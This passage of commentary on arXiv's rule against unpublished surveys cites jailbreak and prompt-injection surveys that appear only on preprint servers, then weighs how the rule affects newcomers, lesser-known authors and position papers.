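The rule hasn't kept every unpublished survey off arXiv. Hong's references include two surveys of jailbreaks and prompt injection, dated 2026, that list arXiv as the only venue. A conference or journal may have accepted them and been left out of the references, or the moderators may have made exceptions. A third survey from 2026 appeared on TechRxiv, another preprint server, which could mean that some authors are posting elsewhere.

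Fewer surveys could help newcomers from other fields if the remaining ones are better, since newcomers usually can't recognise a careless survey from its omissions as an expert can. But the rule also delays careful surveys by unknown teams until reviewers have read them, and position papers that urge one community to pay attention to another now face the same wait.
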